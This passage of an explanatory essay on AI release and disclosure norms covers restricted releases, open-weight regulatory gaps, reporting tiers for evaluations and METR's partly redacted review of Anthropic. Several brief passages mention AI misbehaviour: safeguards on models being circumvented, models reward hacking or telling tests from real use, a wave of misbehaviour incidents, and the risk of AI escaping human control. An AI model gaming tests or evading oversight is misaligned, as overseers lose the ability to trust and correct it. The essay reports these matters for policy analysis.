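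The attempt to redact the method delayed its publication by roughly half a year. By then the success was already public, and two laboratories, two journals and their reviewers had the details. In March 2012 the US government responded with a policy requiring its agencies to look for such risks in the research they fund, before a paper is written. Disputes over publication continued, and in 2018 another journal published an account of making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, despite objections from microbiologists.

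### The 2021 recommendations

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) also tries to move the decision earlier. It makes two recommendations to each of three groups:

- Individual researchers should disclose more about their work and make it normal to discuss its consequences.
- Research leaders should review those consequences earlier and praise people who identify bad ones.
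- Conferences and journals should include consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

None of these norms calls for withholding anything, so they don't directly slow any stage of diffusion. They could help researchers notice a danger while there is still time to choose what to release. But conferences and journals have little influence over frontier models, because the companies that build the models announce them on their own websites without needing a reviewer's approval, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

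### What companies did in 2026

Restricted access has become common practice. *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026), a notice from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, summarises a TIME article about companies limiting who can use their most capable models. Its examples are Claude Mythos and GPT-Rosalind, restricted over fears about hacking and biological research. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had succeeded and published many of its scores, but withheld the parameters and most access to the model.

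Companies hold back less when they are unsure whether a model is dangerous. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards restrict what customers can do with the models, which remain on sale.

In late November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The same day it announced a six-week delay for its latest frontier model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could get longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (CyberScoop, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest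 frontier model to address security*).

Pausing a model's release keeps it from customers, including any who would distil it, but the company can still use it internally. The pause therefore lengthens the period when the capability exists but outsiders can't measure it.

Amodei also proposes a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of the frontier. He accepts that his company's position involves a tension, because a leading company has the most influence over others' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

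### Rules that leave open models out

Most of these restrictions apply to models that stay on a company's servers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of some closed frontier models but, as far as is known, does not cover open models. China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

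Earlier rules had similar gaps. In January 2025 the US government issued an export rule that controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models but exempted models whose parameters were already public. In May it announced that it was dropping the rule. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. The act presumes systemic risk above a fixed amount of training compute, although regulators can also designate models below that threshold. Developers who follow the leaders often train with far less compute, so an open model could stay below the threshold while matching the capabilities of a model that crossed it.

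Exempting open models makes some sense, since a government can't stop the export of a file that anyone can already download. But the exemption means the rules apply mainly to models whose developers can still enforce safeguards. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Z.ai, on offensive hacking and risky biology, and The Next Web reports that the model refused none of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Someone who wanted help with such tasks could use the open model instead.

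Closed models have weaknesses too. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of models from xAI and Google. Those companies can fix their models, but Z.ai cannot fix copies that other people have downloaded.

### When a report is a demonstration

A government can use SaferAI's result to decide whether its rules have a gap, but a criminal can use the same result to choose which model to download. Evaluators often face this problem, because a public report that a model can do something dangerous also demonstrates the capability. Rivals and attackers have more reason to believe an evaluator's report than a company's announcement, because the evaluator has less reason to exaggerate.

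The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading AI companies set up, tries to manage how results from biological safety tests are shared. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information by who should see it.

| Tier | Who sees it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The question, broad methods, models tested, headline results and limitations |
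| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers | Full accounts of the threat, detailed methods, ways to get more out of a model |
| Private | The developer, the evaluator and relevant agencies | Specific weaknesses, training data, private test sets |

The tier can change with the result. Under the Forum's guidelines, reports should not draw undue attention to a model that gives harmful answers and has poor safeguards, but they may name the model if it is already public, because outside experts can then work on the problem. That reasoning is weak for open-weight models, because experts can study the flaw but nobody can make people who have downloaded the model install a fix.

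The Forum also notes that some experts want more openness when an evaluator concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check such a claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Each half of this is sensible, but together they can give the result away. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has crossed the threshold. Evaluators publish a detailed report nine times out of ten if it hasn't, and a brief one nine times out of ten if it has. A brief report then raises the outsiders' estimate to:

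0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69 per cent

Flyorov drew the same sort of inference in 1942 after noticing that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Evaluators could prevent such inferences by reporting every result in the same format, though they would then say less about harmless models.

### The case for sharing what evaluators find

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, whose research centre had incubated the evaluation team ARC Evals (later METR), argued that evaluators should share more, including test results, the tests themselves, and descriptions of models' strengths and weaknesses. He wanted them to share even small improvements in how to build agents if these were hard to separate from the results.

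His main argument is that many failures begin with people underestimating a model. A company that thinks its model is weak will spend too little on protecting it from theft. A careful company may trust a test it shouldn't because it wrongly assumes that its model can't tell the test from real use. Governments respond mainly to what AI systems can do, so they will act late if they learn about those capabilities late.

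Christiano accepts that sharing speeds up AI development, but thinks the harm is small because early interest uses up easy improvements that people would otherwise have made later. He guesses that speeding up progress by one day now, by improving agents, slows later progress by about half a day, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.9 days. He also guesses that a day matters about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful. On those numbers, the later slowdown exactly offsets the earlier speedup. A slowdown of 0.9 days would give a net gain worth 0.8 of a day now, while no slowdown would mean losing the full day. Overall, he puts the benefits of sharing capability information at 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration, which he calls a wild guess.

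He adds that sharing mostly informs outsiders, since people who work with language models every day already know what the models can do. GPT-3 is evidence against this, because publicity about it changed minds at Google and DeepMind, whose staff already worked on language models. The claim is probably truer of the leading laboratories now. OpenAI, for example, was well into developing its rival to Mythos Preview before Anthropic's announcement.

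A second objection is that Christiano was writing mainly about the risk of AI systems escaping human control. He explains that he focused on it because he had met the most resistance to sharing among people worried about that risk. His ratio of 5 to 10 therefore doesn't account for criminals who learn from a report which model to use, and whose gain isn't offset by a later slowdown.

Part of his case has also weakened. He was less worried about speeding up language-model agents because he thought they were an unusually safe kind of AI, since they work in steps that people can follow, and that they might become as useful as people before they showed serious reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored). *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) described a wave of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, after which OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some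 of their training. Those incidents make it harder to call faster progress on agents neutral, but they support his main argument, since evidence about what agents do is more valuable if agents are less safe than people thought.

In 2023, ARC Evals published a description of its tests on GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the design of the agents. Christiano thought it should eventually share considerably more.

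### What Anthropic redacted

Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then learn from each other's safety practices, which they rarely share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators were doing a good job. She accepts that companies will redact some of the evidence to protect their intellectual property.

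A test of that idea came six weeks later. Anthropic had promised METR access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it explained that it could not publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR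 found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR could say where the redactions mattered but not what they hid. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's view that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

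His argument fits the evidence on diffusion. Cottier ranked insights as the most harmful kind of material to publish, and a laboratory that learned exactly which uses of AI had sped up Anthropic's research could copy them. But even with the redactions, every laboratory now knows that a careful outsider believes AI has roughly doubled a rival's pace, and news like that persuades managers to spend more.

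They also kept readers of Anthropic's public risk report from learning how close its estimate of AI's research speedup was to a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in August the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

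Anthropic doesn't always redact. It had the right to veto or cut anything in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and it cut nothing. But those reviewers had read only the internal version of the Risk Report. The November team saw much more and could publish a smaller share of it. Deeper access may usually have this effect, since the most revealing evidence about a laboratory's progress is often also the most useful to its competitors.

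A government body such as AISI could read the unredacted evidence and say whether it agreed with METR. Rivals would learn nothing about the method, and the public would no longer depend on a single evaluator.

### Telling rivals so that they stop

A different proposal, GovAI's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), depends on developers telling their rivals about dangerous capabilities. Developers test their models for such capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They resume once they have studied the capability and put precautions in place.

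The notice reveals the success to the followers best able to use that information, so the plan depends on all of them stopping. A laboratory that joined but kept working would gain a hint about where to look. Even with full compliance, developers outside the agreement could catch up before a six-month pause ended, because open-weight models usually lag by about six months on hacking.

### What each norm slows

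| Norm | Stage it slows | Who it slows | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release of GPT-2 | Acquisition | Everyone who needed a download | About 6 months |
| Restricted access to Mythos Preview | Acquisition | Mainly amateurs and small groups | Just under 5 months, if GLM-5.3 matched it |
| Safeguards on public models | Acquisition | Amateurs, and perhaps rivals that distil | Until an open model without effective safeguards is as good |
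| Redacting the method | Acquisition | Rival developers | 2 months to 2 years, if Ord's estimate for leaks applies |
| Reporting tiers for biology | Mostly acquisition | People who could use the details | Unknown |
| Coordinated pause | Invention and acquisition | Developers that join | As long as all of them comply |

These norms do little about the learning stage. Companies and evaluators usually report a success even when they withhold nearly everything else. That is probably harmless when the news reaches the leading AI laboratories, since most already believe such capabilities are within reach. The news matters more to a government that has not yet decided to pursue them, as Britain's nuclear test seems to have mattered to France.

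Publication norms also have little effect on fielding. Criminal gangs need very little preparation to use a new capability, and publishing less about AI would not much change the training and procurement that slow armies down.

### Software agents and drones need different norms

For an intrusion agent, the best things to hold back are the parameters and unrestricted access, because a criminal who downloads the parameters gets nearly the whole capability. The developer should tell the owners of vulnerable software before the public, and keep the restriction for about as long as the repairs take. It could also use the Partnership on AI's idea of a trigger and reconsider the restriction as soon as an equally capable model can be downloaded, because after that it mostly inconveniences defenders.

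Developers of autonomous drones can't use the same compromise. A company can offer a hacking model through its own servers and watch what customers do with it, but a drone that has to work through jamming must carry its software on board. Every buyer gets a copy, and the enemy may recover one from any drone that crashes without exploding. Developers therefore have to decide before the first sale who gets the software.

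There is also nobody obvious to warn. The Partnership on AI saw the same problem with realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human eyesight that no company can repair. A drone that picks its own targets threatens vehicles, airports and power stations, which have many owners and no single update that would protect them all. Protecting them takes years, so their owners need early warning. A warning probably helps them more than it helps an armed group, which is short of parts and skills rather than ideas.

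A warning can describe a dangerous capability without advertising the product. Arms makers generally publicise their successes and keep their methods private, and good press from several wars helped Turkey sell its drones. An airport operator needs to know what a drone can do and how soon others may have it, but not which model to buy.

Holding back general research on computer vision would achieve little, because free object-detection programs have been available since 2015. Battlefield data and the targeting models trained on it are still scarce, so restricting them could delay a follower by much longer. Britain already limits access to the data, which is the hardest part to reproduce, by opening Ukraine's collection to no more than twelve selected companies.
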